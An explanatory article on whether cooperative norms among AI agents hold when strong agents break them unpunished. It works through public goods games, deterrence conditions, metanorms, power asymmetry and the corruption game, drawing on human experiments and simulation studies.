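# Do cooperative norms among AI agents survive when the strongest agents break them unpunished?

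## How does punishment keep a norm in place among AI agents?

A norm is a rule of behaviour that the members of a group share, expect one another to follow, and tend to penalise one another for breaking. Human groups depend on norms to manage queues, taxes and fishing grounds, and researchers now ask whether groups of AI agents can depend on them too. An AI agent is a computer program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. When several agents share a budget or another resource, each can often do better for itself by breaking the rule while the rest keep it. Punishment removes that advantage, but it works only on agents that the others can hurt. Some agents may be too strong for this, because they have more control over what happens to the others than the others have over what happens to them. Whether a cooperative norm survives when such agents break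 it unpunished is an open question.

Definitions of a norm can start from people's expectations or from what an outsider can observe. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) applies to artificial agents, a person follows a social norm because she expects enough others to follow it, and because she believes they think she should and may penalise her if she does not. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can pick up an unfamiliar community's rules, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permitted or forbidden, backed by visible sanctions. This second definition is easier to program, but agents may all behave alike for reasons unrelated to a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) therefore argues that experimenters have to make the agents' expectations observable too.

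Defection means breaking the cooperative rule for private gain in a way that harms the group. A sanction is a loss that others impose on an agent for defecting, such as a fine, exclusion, or a refusal to deal with it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), for example, agents can report one another. Under the simplest scheme, a report always removes the accused agent, which earns nothing from then on.

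Most of the research concerns two kinds of agent. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and a sanction reduces that reward. In NormGym, for example, the program subtracts a fixed penalty each time the agent breaks the hidden rule. A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose its actions from a description of the situation, and any sanction is included in that description. In principle, such an agent could learn from a single sanction, whether it or a neighbour received it. However, Li and colleagues found that models sometimes changed course after being sanctioned themselves but made poor use of the sanctions they saw others receive. The best model finished its task without a violation in only 55.3% of the tests. Punishing one language-model agent may therefore do less to deter the others than one would hope.

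### A public goods game with five agents

The standard way to study all this is the public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a common pot that grows and then splits equally among them. Suppose five agents hold 20 tokens each, and the pot grows by a factor of 1.6. Each agent gets back a fifth of the enlarged pot, whatever it paid in. Since 1.6 divided by 5 is 0.32, an agent that gives *g* tokens when the whole group gives *G* ends the round with

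20 − *g* + 0.32 × *G*

An agent that puts a token in the pot gets 0.32 back, a loss of 0.68, while the group gains 0.6. If all five agents give everything, each ends with 32 tokens, compared with the 20 each keeps if nobody gives.

If one agent defects while the other four give everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and grows to 128, so each share is 25.6. The four cooperators end with 25.6 tokens each, and the defector ends with 45.6 because it also kept its original 20. That is 13.6 more than the defector would have had by cooperating, and each of the others has 6.4 less. Defecting gains an agent 13.6 whatever the others do, because it would lose 0.68 on each of the 20 tokens it gave. If all five agents follow this reasoning, each finishes with 20 tokens instead of the 32 it would have had if everyone had cooperated.

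The cooperators could retaliate by withholding their own tokens next time. This works in pairs, but *When Punishment Pays* points out that it fails in larger groups, because nobody can punish one defector this way without further damaging the group's cooperation. If a cooperator keeps its 20 tokens in protest, its three innocent partners lose 6.4 tokens each and cannot tell it apart from a second defector.

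The usual design adds a second stage, in which players see what each has given and can spend tokens to destroy the tokens of a chosen target. A common rate is three to one, meaning the target loses three tokens for each token the punisher spends. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* used that rate and cites earlier experiments in which it was enough to raise cooperation. If the four cooperators spend 4.6 tokens between them, or 1.15 each, the defector loses 13.8, slightly more than the 13.6 it gained by defecting. It ends with 31.8, when cooperating would have given it 32. The punishers also end the round worse off, with 24.45 each. If the threat is believable, nobody has to carry it out, and everyone collects 32.

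The general rule is the deterrence condition. Punishment deters an agent when

gain from defecting ≤ chance of a sanction × size of the sanction

If detection is certain, a sanction of 13.6 tokens is enough to deter an agent that weighs gains and losses by their averages. If the others notice only half of all defections, the sanction has to double to 27.2, which takes about 9 tokens of spending. If they notice one in ten, it would have to be 136, but the defector has only 45.6 to lose. In this game, even a fine that takes everything fails to deter defection once the chance of a sanction drops below about 30%. Exclusion can take more from a defector than a fine can, because an agent shut out of the pot misses out on 12 tokens in every later round in which the others cooperate. Two such rounds outweigh the gain from defecting.

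According to *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024), sanctions resolve the dilemma in games generally if defecting yields more than cooperating before the losses from others' sanctions are subtracted from each player's payoff, and less afterwards. *Normative Modules* adds that the punishers must also coordinate, because many schemes of who punishes what could sustain cooperation and the group has to settle on one. Coordination matters in the five-agent game because if only one of the four cooperators spends its 1.15 tokens on punishment, the defector loses 3.45 and is still about 10 tokens ahead. Sarkar and colleagues propose an authority that announces which acts are punishable, so that the members direct their sanctions at the same target.

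### What people do when they can punish

None of this explains why a player would give up tokens to punish another. A player who cares only about its own tokens won't punish in the last round, because there is no later behaviour to influence. Everyone can foresee this, so there is no reason to punish in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Standard theory therefore predicts that no one will punish and, without a credible threat of punishment, no one will contribute.

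Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested the prediction on 112 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four with 20 tokens each, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. They played ten periods with a punishment stage and ten without, in either order. Some kept the same partners throughout, and others changed groups at random every period. In the punishment stage, any member could assign up to ten points to any other. Each point cut the target's earnings for that period by 10%, and the cost to the punisher rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. The players were anonymous, and the computer shuffled the order in which it listed their contributions, so nobody could build a reputation.

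Under these terms, players could deter free-riding at little expense. A lone free-rider among three full contributors earns 44, compared with 32 if it had cooperated. If the other three each spend one token to assign it a punishment point, it loses 13.2, which is more than it gained by free-riding. This deterrent depended on players being willing to spend the token, and many were.

| Mean contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
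|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all ten periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, final period | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all ten periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, final period | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the final period, 82.5% of players in fixed groups gave their whole endowment when punishment was possible. Without punishment, 53% of the same people gave nothing. The further a player's contribution fell below the average of the others, the more punishment points that player received, and players who gave more than the average received far fewer. In fixed groups, 89% of those punished for giving less than their whole endowment gave more in the next period, by 4.6 tokens on average.

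Peer punishment, in which individual members pay to sanction others, can reduce a group's earnings at first. In the first three periods of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, punishment raised contributions, but groups with the punishment stage earned less than groups without it. Fixed groups with punishment earned more from the fourth period onward and were about 20% ahead by the last. Groups with changing members came out ahead only in the last two periods.

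Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran the game with 7,100 people under 360 different sets of conditions. Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment, a much smaller increase than in Zurich and from a much higher base. On average, it lowered the groups' earnings. The effect on earnings ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% reduction depending on the setting, and the best single predictor was whether the players could talk to each other. There is strong evidence, then, that punishment makes people contribute, but whether it makes the group better off depends on the setting.

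Among reinforcement-learning agents, too, the most cooperative populations did not earn the most. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, compared populations in which agents could punish their own partners, populations in which outsiders could punish, and populations with both options. Populations with both options cooperated the most and did so soonest, but those that relied on punishment by partners alone earned significantly more in total. A designer who tunes a group of agents for the highest rate of rule-keeping may therefore reduce the group's total earnings.

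### Who pays for the punishing?

In the five-agent example, one agent has defected and the four cooperators are about to spend 1.15 tokens each on punishing it. If one cooperator leaves the punishment to the other three, it keeps its full 25.6 tokens, while they spend about 1.53 each and end with roughly 24.1. It still shares in whatever order the punishment restores. Cooperating but leaving others to pay for punishment is called second-order free-riding. In theory, agents that do this should gradually displace the punishers, because they always do slightly better, and once the punishers have gone, the defectors can return.

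In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that a group also punish those who fail to punish defectors, a norm he called a metanorm. He tested it in a simulation that Galan and Izquierdo (2005) later rebuilt and described in detail in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Twenty agents take turns at a chance to defect. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Each of the others has some chance of seeing the defection. That chance varies from one opportunity to the next, and the agent knows it before it acts. Any agent that sees the defection may punish it, which takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher. Each agent acts on two traits, boldness (the risk of being seen that it will accept) and vengefulness (how often it punishes the defections it sees). After every four rounds, high scorers leave two copies of themselves and low scorers leave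 none, with a few random mutations.

Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations without the metanorm had three quite different outcomes, and he concluded, correctly, that the norm would usually collapse. Punishing lowers an agent's own score, so vengeful agents leave fewer copies, and bold agents do better as vengefulness declines.

Axelrod then added the metanorm, under which an agent that sees a defection and does not punish it risks a loss of 9 from every other agent that catches it. The norm took hold in all five runs, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

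That conclusion did not hold up in longer simulations. Galan and Izquierdo ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which would have been impractical in 1986. After 100 generations the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. The metanorm weakens because, once boldness is low, the few remaining defections are ones that hardly anyone is likely to see, and an agent that lets one pass is just as unlikely to be caught. Skipping the punishment saves that agent 2 points, which outweighs the expected penalty whenever the chance of being seen is below about 1 in 81, even if everyone else is fully vengeful. Vengefulness then drifts downward unnoticed until no agent is willing to punish a bold mutant.

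The result is also fragile in other ways. The norm collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo cut to a tenth both the payoff an agent loses by metapunishing and the penalty it imposes. They reasoned, sensibly, that people criticize a latecomer far more than they criticize colleagues who ignore the lateness. The norm also collapsed under another equally plausible rule for choosing which agents to copy. Oddly, raising the temptation to defect from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in almost every run, because more frequent defections gave punishers more occasion to punish.

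The model relies on the assumption that a single trait, vengefulness, sets both how readily an agent punishes defectors and how readily it punishes non-punishers. If the two are separate, agents can punish defectors without punishing non-punishers, which calls for a further norm against that, and so on without end. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without the link. Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, whose replication generally supported Axelrod, found that the metanorm did not need it. This unresolved disagreement matters for designers who might want to apply the idea to language-model agents, as Warnakulasuriya et al. (2025) have begun to do in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe another way to stop the regress, in which members pay into a fund for fines before play begins. Anyone who does not contribute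 is then visible even when nobody has defected. This is a step towards central punishment, in which one authority that the members fund or appoint imposes the sanctions.

In both the experiments with people and Axelrod's original model, punishment could hurt every player. In Zurich, each player started every period with the same 20 tokens, and ten punishment points from the others wiped out anyone's earnings for that period. Axelrod's twenty agents all faced the same odds of being seen defecting and the same loss of 9 when punished. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features of the game, from group size to the price of a punishment, but none made one player harder to punish than another. Prietula and Conway studied groups whose members differ in power and found that metanorms fail there unless a more elaborate structure of sanctions backs them up. Most of the evidence that punishment sustains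 cooperation therefore comes from groups of equals. The deterrence condition has to hold for each agent separately. If no available sanction outweighs an agent's gain from defecting, that agent has impunity, however well the same sanctions work on everyone else.

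## When is an agent too strong to punish?

An agent can break rules with impunity for several reasons. The others' sanctions may barely hurt it, or it may retaliate against whoever punishes it. It may break the rule unseen, or be in charge of enforcing it. The others may also depend on it too heavily to exclude it. These reasons affect different parts of the deterrence condition, so a remedy for one may not address another. For example, better monitoring does not help when the others can already see the agent defecting but cannot hurt it.

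| Source of impunity | What it changes in the deterrence condition |
|---|---|
| Sanctions hurt the agent little | Size of the sanction |
| The agent can retaliate | Chance of a sanction, because punishers hold back |
| Its defections go unseen | Chance of a sanction |
| It controls the enforcement | Chance of a sanction, which can fall to zero |
| The others need it too much to exclude it | Size of the sanction, because nobody believes the threat of exclusion |

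A strong agent may also gain more by defecting. In the five-agent game, an agent with 20 tokens gains 13.6 by withholding them, and one with 100 tokens would gain 68.

### Sanctions that barely hurt

Suppose all five agents hold 20 tokens again, but one is strong and loses only 0.5 tokens, instead of 3, for each token the others spend on punishing it. The others can cancel an ordinary defector's gain of 13.6 tokens by spending 4.6, but they need to spend 27.2 to cancel the same gain for the strong agent.

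Punishing the strong agent takes 6.8 tokens from each of the four cooperators. They had 25.6 each after it defected, so they end with 18.8, which is less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed. The strong agent ends with 32, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. Together, the five agents lose 40.8 tokens to the punishment.

The cooperators can still punish the strong agent at this price, and they could even gain by it. If punishment brought the strong agent back into line for good, each cooperator would recover its 6.8 tokens within two rounds, because the strong agent's contribution is worth 6.4 tokens a round to each of them. But the temptation to leave the punishing to others is much greater, because a cooperator that does so saves 6.8 tokens instead of 1.15. The other three then have to spend about 9 tokens each. Deterrence becomes impossible at a lower rate,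 when each token spent takes less than about 0.13 from the strong agent, because even the 102.4 tokens the four cooperators hold between them are then not enough.

Whether punishment can sustain cooperation also depends on how much the pot multiplies contributions. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026) models a population with two subgroups, a dominant one that punishes cheaply and effectively and a weaker one that pays more to do less damage. The dominant subgroup can spread cooperation when its cooperators are common, but the weaker one can do so only if the multiplication factor is larger. One reason may be that a larger factor reduces the gain from defecting. In the five-agent game, if the pot tripled contributions instead of multiplying them by 1.6, a defector would gain only 8 tokens, and deterring the strong agent would cost 16.

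### Retaliation, secrecy and control of the enforcement

Fewer agents will want to punish an agent that can retaliate, even though the sanction itself may be as large as ever. Suppose a defector responds to punishment by spending 4 tokens on one of the punishers at the usual rate of three to one. That punisher loses 12 tokens after spending only 1.15 on the original punishment. People seem to anticipate retaliation. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, cite a study in which fear of it was the most common reason people gave for not confronting someone who drops litter. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite evolutionary models in which peer punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, once players have richer strategies such as retaliation.

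Secrecy also lowers the chance of a sanction, which makes weak sanctions even less of a deterrent. If the others notice only half of the strong agent's defections, they have to spend 54.4 tokens each time they catch it, which leaves each of them with 12. *Punishment Cannot Sustain Cooperation in a Public Good Game with Free-Rider Anonymity* shows that punishment fails to sustain cooperation in the extreme case, where players cannot tell who defected.

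An agent that controls enforcement, whether openly or through bribery and false reports, has no sanction to fear unless it punishes itself. Gizatulina (2007), in *Symmetric Third-Party Governance of Trades*, modelled this as trade between two parties where only the stronger can punish cheating. Each party earns 1 if both trade honestly and 0 if both cheat. A party that cheats an honest partner takes an extra amount from that partner. If the weaker party does this, it must then pay the stronger one a penalty.

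A harsher penalty makes the weak party in this market more honest and the strong party less so. Suppose an honest party loses 2 when its partner cheats. In Gizatulina's equations, a penalty of 2.5 leads the weak party to trade honestly 43% of the time and the strong party 67%. With a penalty of 3, both are honest half the time. The heavier penalty discourages the weak party from cheating, and since honest partners are the most profitable ones to cheat, the strong party cheats more. At a penalty of 3, the weak party gains nothing, on average, from trading. Above that, it does better not to trade, which leaves the strong party without a partner.

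A moderate one-sided penalty is better for the weak party than no enforcement, because without a penalty both parties would cheat. So an enforcer that exempts itself can be worth having. But the group cannot stop the enforcer's own cheating by letting it impose harsher penalties.

### When the others cannot afford exclusion

Excluding an agent seems like the natural response when fines cannot hurt it. In the basic five-agent game, the others lose nothing by doing so, because four agents that give everything still end with 32 tokens each.

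Excluding the strong agent can hurt the others if the pot grows partly because of it, perhaps because only it can do a certain job. Suppose the pot grows by a factor of 1.6 with the strong agent and 1.2 without it. The other four agents end with 24 tokens each if they exclude it, and 25.6 if they keep it in and let it defect. Each round of exclusion therefore leaves each of them 1.6 tokens worse off than being exploited would. They might accept that for a while to bring the strong agent back, but it has reason to doubt that they will keep excluding it.

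### The limit on any threat

When the same agents interact repeatedly, they can threaten one agent with more than a single round of fines, because they can withdraw their cooperation for good. But no threat can push the agent below what game theorists call its minmax payoff, the most it can get while all the others do their worst to it. No cooperative equilibrium can give the agent less than this on average, because it would then do better to ignore the threats and look after itself.

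In the five-agent game, an agent that can always leave with its tokens has a minmax payoff of 20, which is 12 less than it earns by cooperating. The threat of permanent exclusion outweighs the gain from one defection if each round has at least a 53% chance of being followed by another.

Now suppose the agent could earn 30 tokens a round on its own. The others can then threaten to take away only 2, and the threat works only if the chance of another round is at least 87%. If the agent could earn 32 or more alone, no threat would make it cooperate on these terms, however long the game lasted.

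The group could still keep a strong agent cooperating by offering it better terms. According to a group of results known as folk theorems, almost any outcome that gives every player more than its minmax payoff can be an equilibrium, if the players are patient enough and can see what the others do (with some technical conditions). Suppose the strong agent could earn 35 tokens a round alone, and the four others would earn only 24 each without it. If each of the four paid it one token a round to stay and cooperate, it would have 36 and they would have 31 each. A rule can therefore bind a strong agent if it favours that agent enough, but the group would have to give up the equal split it started with.

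### How much inequality can reciprocity bear?

*Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) calculates this limit for pairs whose only sanction is to stop cooperating. In each round, each player chooses whether to pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit. The strong player gives (1 + *a*)*b* and the weak player gives (1 − *a*)*b*, where *a* is zero between equals and approaches 1 as the inequality grows. Strength here means having more to give, and so more to withhold. The two benefits always add up to 2*b*.

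After each round, the players meet again with probability *w*. A player either always defects or reciprocates, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. When the partner reciprocates, a strong player that cooperates earns (1 − *a*)*b* − *c* per round, over an expected 1/(1 − *w*) rounds. If it defects, it earns (1 − *a*)*b* once and nothing after that. Cooperating is better if

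((1 − *a*)*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*) > (1 − *a*)*b*

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* and simplifying gives

*c* < *w* × (1 − *a*)*b*

This is the deterrence condition again. By defecting, the strong player saves *c*. The sanction is the loss of the weak player's next gift, worth (1 − *a*)*b*, and it takes effect only if the two meet again. Rearranged, reciprocity can hold only if

*w* > *c* / ((1 − *a*)*b*)

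The same steps for the weak player give a lower threshold, *c* / ((1 + *a*)*b*), because it receives the larger gift. So the strong player is always the first to lose its reason to cooperate. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.4, the thresholds are:

| Inequality *a* | Chance of meeting again that the strong player needs | Chance that the weak player needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
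| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | None is enough | 0.25 |

At *a* = 0.6, the weak player's gift is worth 0.4, exactly what the strong player gives up to keep receiving it. Cooperation then leaves the strong player with zero, which is also its minmax payoff, since it can get zero by giving nothing and receiving nothing. Cooperation would still produce a surplus of 1.2 per round, but all of it would go to the weak player. The strong player defects because its partner has too little to offer, even if it has no special appetite for exploitation.

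Meeting the threshold does not guarantee cooperation either, because universal defection is stable at every value of *a* and *w*. A population in which everyone defects at the start will keep defecting unless something disturbs it.

In a second version of the model, power varies, and each individual is as likely to be the strong one in an encounter as the weak one. Strategies can treat equals, stronger partners and weaker partners differently, which makes eight possible strategies. Colnaghi and colleagues computed which would spread in finite populations where individuals with higher payoffs leave more copies. Strategies that depended on power almost never did best. Defecting on everyone did best when repeat meetings were rare, and reciprocating with everyone did best when they were common. Average cooperation fell as inequality grew, more steeply where repeat meetings were more likely.

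The results were different in the snowdrift game, in which two people are stuck behind a snowdrift that either could clear alone. If both cooperate, each does half the work. When power is fixed, the threshold for mutual cooperation is the same as before. When it varies and repeat meetings are not too likely, evolution favours individuals that cooperate with equals and stronger partners but defect on weaker ones. With *a* = 0.5 and the same values of *b* and *c*, a weak player that clears the snow alone still comes out 0.7 ahead, while a strong player would lose 0.3. Weak players therefore do the work, and benefit from others doing it when they become strong. An AI agent that is strong because it has a better model or a larger budget may stay strong, in which case its weaker partners would never get that benefit from it.

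Experiments with people broadly support the model. According to Colnaghi and colleagues, earlier studies found less cooperation in unequal prisoner's dilemmas than in equal ones. Players with less to gain were more tempted to defect, while players with more to gain were readier to start cooperating and slower to retaliate. But Colnaghi and colleagues also cite a 2019 analysis of public goods games by Hauser and colleagues in which inequality sometimes helped. Very unequal endowments alone prevented reciprocal cooperation, but unequal endowments promoted it when the rewards of cooperation were unequal too.

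Training agents to prefer equal rewards may not solve the problem. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, found that it can encourage defection among reinforcement-learning agents that differ in ability or rewards. In one of their examples, two prisoners who cooperate get sentences of 1 and 6 years, because the second has a previous conviction that adds five years to every outcome. If the second prisoner defects, the sentences become 3 and 5 years. The gap shrinks from five years to two, so training that penalises inequality rewards the defection.

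Demir and colleagues instead compare how well each agent does within its own range of possible rewards, and hold agents with more influence over the environment to a higher standard. Cooperation emerged faster than under existing methods. This is a promising way to make a strong agent cooperate without punishing it, but it works only if the designer controls how that agent learns.

### Experiments with unequal punishing power

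The best evidence that unequal power can be harmless comes from Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*. They had groups of four play a public goods game in which one strong player's punishment did more damage per unit spent than the three weak players' did. They compared four versions of this game with two in which all the players were equally strong.

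Nikiforakis and colleagues saw reasons to expect that a strong player could either help or harm cooperation. It might enforce cooperation alone, which would reduce second-order free-riding and settle who should punish. But it would have less to fear from the others, so it might free-ride, and the others might then follow its example. The group would also depend on that one player's willingness to enforce cooperation.

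The unequal groups cooperated as much as equal groups with the same average punishing power, and were just as efficient. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak, punished more, and still earned more. However, an earlier working version by Nikiforakis and colleagues reported that strong players contributed less than weak ones, so the finding about their contributions is less secure than the finding about whole groups.

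None of these strong players was close to being immune to punishment. Each unit a weak player spent on punishment took more than one unit from its target, so a strong player was at least twice as easy to hurt as the strong agent in the five-agent example. Players did not learn who had punished them, so they could not target retaliation. Nikiforakis and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which cooperation broke down when punishment was too ineffective. Their own result is good evidence that a group can tolerate a member that punishes more effectively than the rest, as long as the rest can still punish it.

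Other kinds of inequality may do more damage. In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl studied groups in which some members gain so much from the public good that contributing is in their own interest. These groups were less effective than ordinary groups at using sanctions to raise everyone's contributions, and they aimed less of their punishment at the worst free-riders.

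Bone and colleagues came closer to real impunity in their 2015 experiment, in which 120 people played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 50 rounds. Defecting gained a player 2 units whatever the partner did. A weak player could pay 1 unit to fine their partner 1 unit, while a strong player could pay 1 unit to fine their partner 4. Even a certain fine from a weak player was therefore too small to deter anyone who cared only about money. Yet strong players cooperated with weak partners in 78% of the rounds in which both took part, slightly less than the 84% between two strong players.

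The fines do not explain this. When a strong player defected on a weak partner that had cooperated, it switched to cooperating in the next round 61% of the time if the partner punished it and 59% if not. Larger fines were followed by less switching. Between two strong players, defectors switched 71% of the time if a cooperating partner did not punish them and 22% if it did. The partner's behaviour mattered more. Overall, defectors switched 48% of the time after the partner had cooperated and 10% after the partner had also defected.

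Also contrary to expectation, both kinds of player retaliated against strong partners in more than a fifth of the cases where they could. No player ever retaliated against a weak partner, perhaps because a fine of 1 unit was too small to provoke it.

Bone and colleagues suspected that the all-or-nothing choice between cooperating and defecting had hidden the effect of punishment, so they ran a second experiment with another 120 people. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016), players chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. A strong player's fine was now 6 units, enough to cancel the bonus for stopping first. Punishment from strong players still did not increase cooperation. In both experiments, both weak and strong players cooperated most with strong partners.

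Strong players had little to fear from fines, but they probably kept cooperating partly because their partners could stop. In the first experiment, mutual cooperation earned each player 1 unit a round, and a partner that defected or sat out could reduce that to zero. The players expected between 20 and 100 rounds, so a player who permanently lost a partner's cooperation would have lost far more than the 2 units gained from one defection. This deterrent is weaker in a larger group, because nobody can withhold cooperation from the defector alone.

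## Can the weak keep a norm that the strong break?

If strong agents break a rule but punish weaker agents for breaking it, the weak still have a reason to cooperate. In 2011 the biologists Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán modelled this situation mathematically as the corruption game, and concluded that punishers who are exempt from punishment can keep everyone else cooperating. Duéñez-Guzmán revised this favourable view in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012), which showed that a small change to the model makes honest punishment possible, and that honest punishers leave the group much better off.

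In these models, a corrupt punisher is an agent that defects while punishing others for defecting. It is strong in the sense that it loses less than other defectors when punished.

### Why an exemption might help

The argument for corrupt punishers starts from second-order free-riding, in which cooperators that leave punishment to others tend to drive out those that punish. Letting punishers break the norm without being punished can make up for this disadvantage. Úbeda explained in ScienceBlog's *UT researcher finds power and corruption may be good for society* that law enforcers enjoy the benefits of a lawful society, and that being able to dodge the law compensates them for enforcing it. But he and Duéñez-Guzmán also found that cooperation breaks down if the enforcers have too much power.

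The corruption game seems to fit some insects. Among the tree wasps that Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin cite, queens and defectors do most of the punishing. But the game could not explain a Japanese ant species in which workers that follow the rule attack those that break it.

### The four strategies

In the 2012 version, agents meet in random pairs. Each agent either cooperates or defects, and either punishes defectors or does not, which makes four strategies. The table shows what each row's strategy earns against each column's.

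| | Cooperator | Ordinary defector | Honest punisher | Corrupt punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | *r* | −*s* | *r* − *e* | −*s* − *e* |
| Ordinary defector | *t* | 0 | *t* − *p* | −*p* |
| Honest punisher | *r* + *e* | −*s* − *c* | *r* | −*s* − *c* |
| Corrupt punisher | *t* + *e* | −*c* | *t* − *q* | −*q* − *c* |

In their simulations, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin set *r* = 2, *t* = 4, *s* = 1, *c* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.01. With these values, two cooperators earn 2 each. A defector that exploits a cooperator earns 4, and the cooperator loses 1. Two ordinary defectors earn nothing. A punisher loses 0.2 each time it punishes. Punishment takes *p* from an ordinary defector but only *q* from a corrupt punisher, so the gap between *p* and *q* measures how far corrupt punishers are exempt.

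The model adds a tiny payment, *e*, that non-punishing cooperators make to any punisher they meet. It could represent a tax, or the higher status that people give to someone who shows anger at an injustice. If nobody defects, an honest punisher earns 2 and a cooperator among honest punishers earns 1.99, so second-order free-riding no longer gives a higher payoff. But the payment is too small to cover the cost of punishing once more than about 5% of the population defects. If punishers lost status instead of gaining it, honest punishment could not last.

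Strategies spread according to the replicator equation, a standard model of both genetic evolution and the copying of successful behaviour. If *xᵢ* is the share of agents using strategy *i*, then

rate of change of *xᵢ* = *xᵢ* × (average payoff of strategy *i* − average payoff of the population)

A strategy becomes more common when it earns more than average and rarer when it earns less. A mixture of strategies is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

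### How much exemption is too much?

Universal defection is always stable in this game, because a lone cooperator among defectors loses 1 in each meeting and a lone corrupt punisher loses 0.2 by punishing defectors.

A corrupt order, made up of corrupt punishers and usually some cooperators, is stable if

*p* > *q* + *c*

When two corrupt punishers meet, each loses *q* from being punished and *c* from punishing the other. One that stopped punishing would save *c* but lose its exemption, so it would lose *p* instead of *q*. It therefore keeps punishing as long as the exemption saves it more than *c*, or *p* − *q* > *c*.

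An honest order, made up of honest punishers with at most a few corrupt ones, is stable if

*p* > *t* − *r* and *q* > a threshold close to *t* − *r*

Here the gain from defecting on a cooperating agent, *t* − *r*, is 2, and the exact threshold for *q* is about 1.95. The same deterrence condition applies separately to ordinary defectors and to punishers. The two penalties can differ, but each has to outweigh the gain from defecting.

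With *p* fixed at 5, three values of *q* give three different sets of stable outcomes:

| Penalty *q* on corrupt punishers | Corrupt order | Honest order | Universal defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stable, average payoff −0.75 | Unstable | Stable, average payoff 0 |
| 3 | Stable, average payoff 0.56 | Stable, average payoff 2 | Stable, average payoff 0 |
| 5 | Unstable | Stable, average payoff 2 | Stable, average payoff 0 |

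The mixture in the corrupt order follows from the payoff table. Let *k* be the share of corrupt punishers, with cooperators making up the rest. When *q* = 1, a cooperator earns on average

2(1 − *k*) − 1.01*k* = 2 − 3.01*k*

and a corrupt punisher earns

4.01(1 − *k*) − 1.2*k* = 4.01 − 5.21*k*

The mixture settles where the two strategies earn the same, about −0.75 each, which gives *k* = 2.01 / 2.2, or about 91%. If corrupt punishers rose to 95%, they would earn less than the cooperators and decline, and if they fell to 85%, they would earn more and recover.

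Raising *q* to 3 cuts the share of corrupt punishers to 48%. Raising *p*, the penalty on ordinary defectors, has no effect because the mixture contains none. In Gizatulina's market, harsher penalties for the weak made the enforcer, who was the strong party, cheat more.

### A stable norm can be worse than none

With *q* = 1, the corrupt order leaves everyone worse off than if all agents defected and nobody punished. About 83% of all meetings are between two corrupt punishers, where neither exploits the other and each loses 1.2. Yet no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A corrupt punisher that became an ordinary defector would average −4.2, and one that became honest would average −0.92.

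A corrupt order can therefore be stable without being better than universal defection. With these numbers and *p* = 5, it is stable whenever *q* is below 4.8, but it beats universal defection only if *q* is also above about 1.8. Even when *q* is just below 4.8, its average payoff is slightly under 1, about half what the honest order provides. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin chose the payoffs to explore the model and did not measure them in any real group. With other payoffs, the range in which corruption helps could be wider or narrower.

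The calculation also assumes that agents cannot leave. If any agent could refuse to interact and earn zero, the cooperators at *q* = 1 would do so, and the corrupt punishers would have nobody to exploit.

Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán argued that societies could use corruption to their advantage, and that punishers should always face lighter penalties than everyone else. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin reply with evidence from human societies, where corruption tends to accompany more crime, less trust and weaker economic development. We would expect the opposite if corruption were generally a useful way to reward enforcers, though these correlations cannot show that corruption causes the problems.

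### Can a corrupt order become an honest one?

Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin recommend penalties that are harsh and roughly equal. They started simulations from populations made up almost entirely of corrupt punishers, with small amounts of the other strategies. Up to 80% of these runs ended in the honest order, and the proportion was highest when *p* and *q* were about equal, rather than when corrupt punishers were punished much more harshly than other defectors.

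These starting points favour honesty more than a long-established corrupt order would. Suppose the population has settled at 91% corrupt punishers and 9% cooperators, with only a handful of honest punishers, and *q* then jumps from 1 to 5. Corrupt punishers now average −4.4 and quickly decline. But cooperators average −0.75 and honest punishers −0.92, so most agents that abandon corruption become cooperators that do not punish. When corrupt punishers have fallen to about a third of the population, ordinary defectors earn slightly more than anyone else and begin to take over. The population ends in universal defection, where agents still earn more than −0.75.

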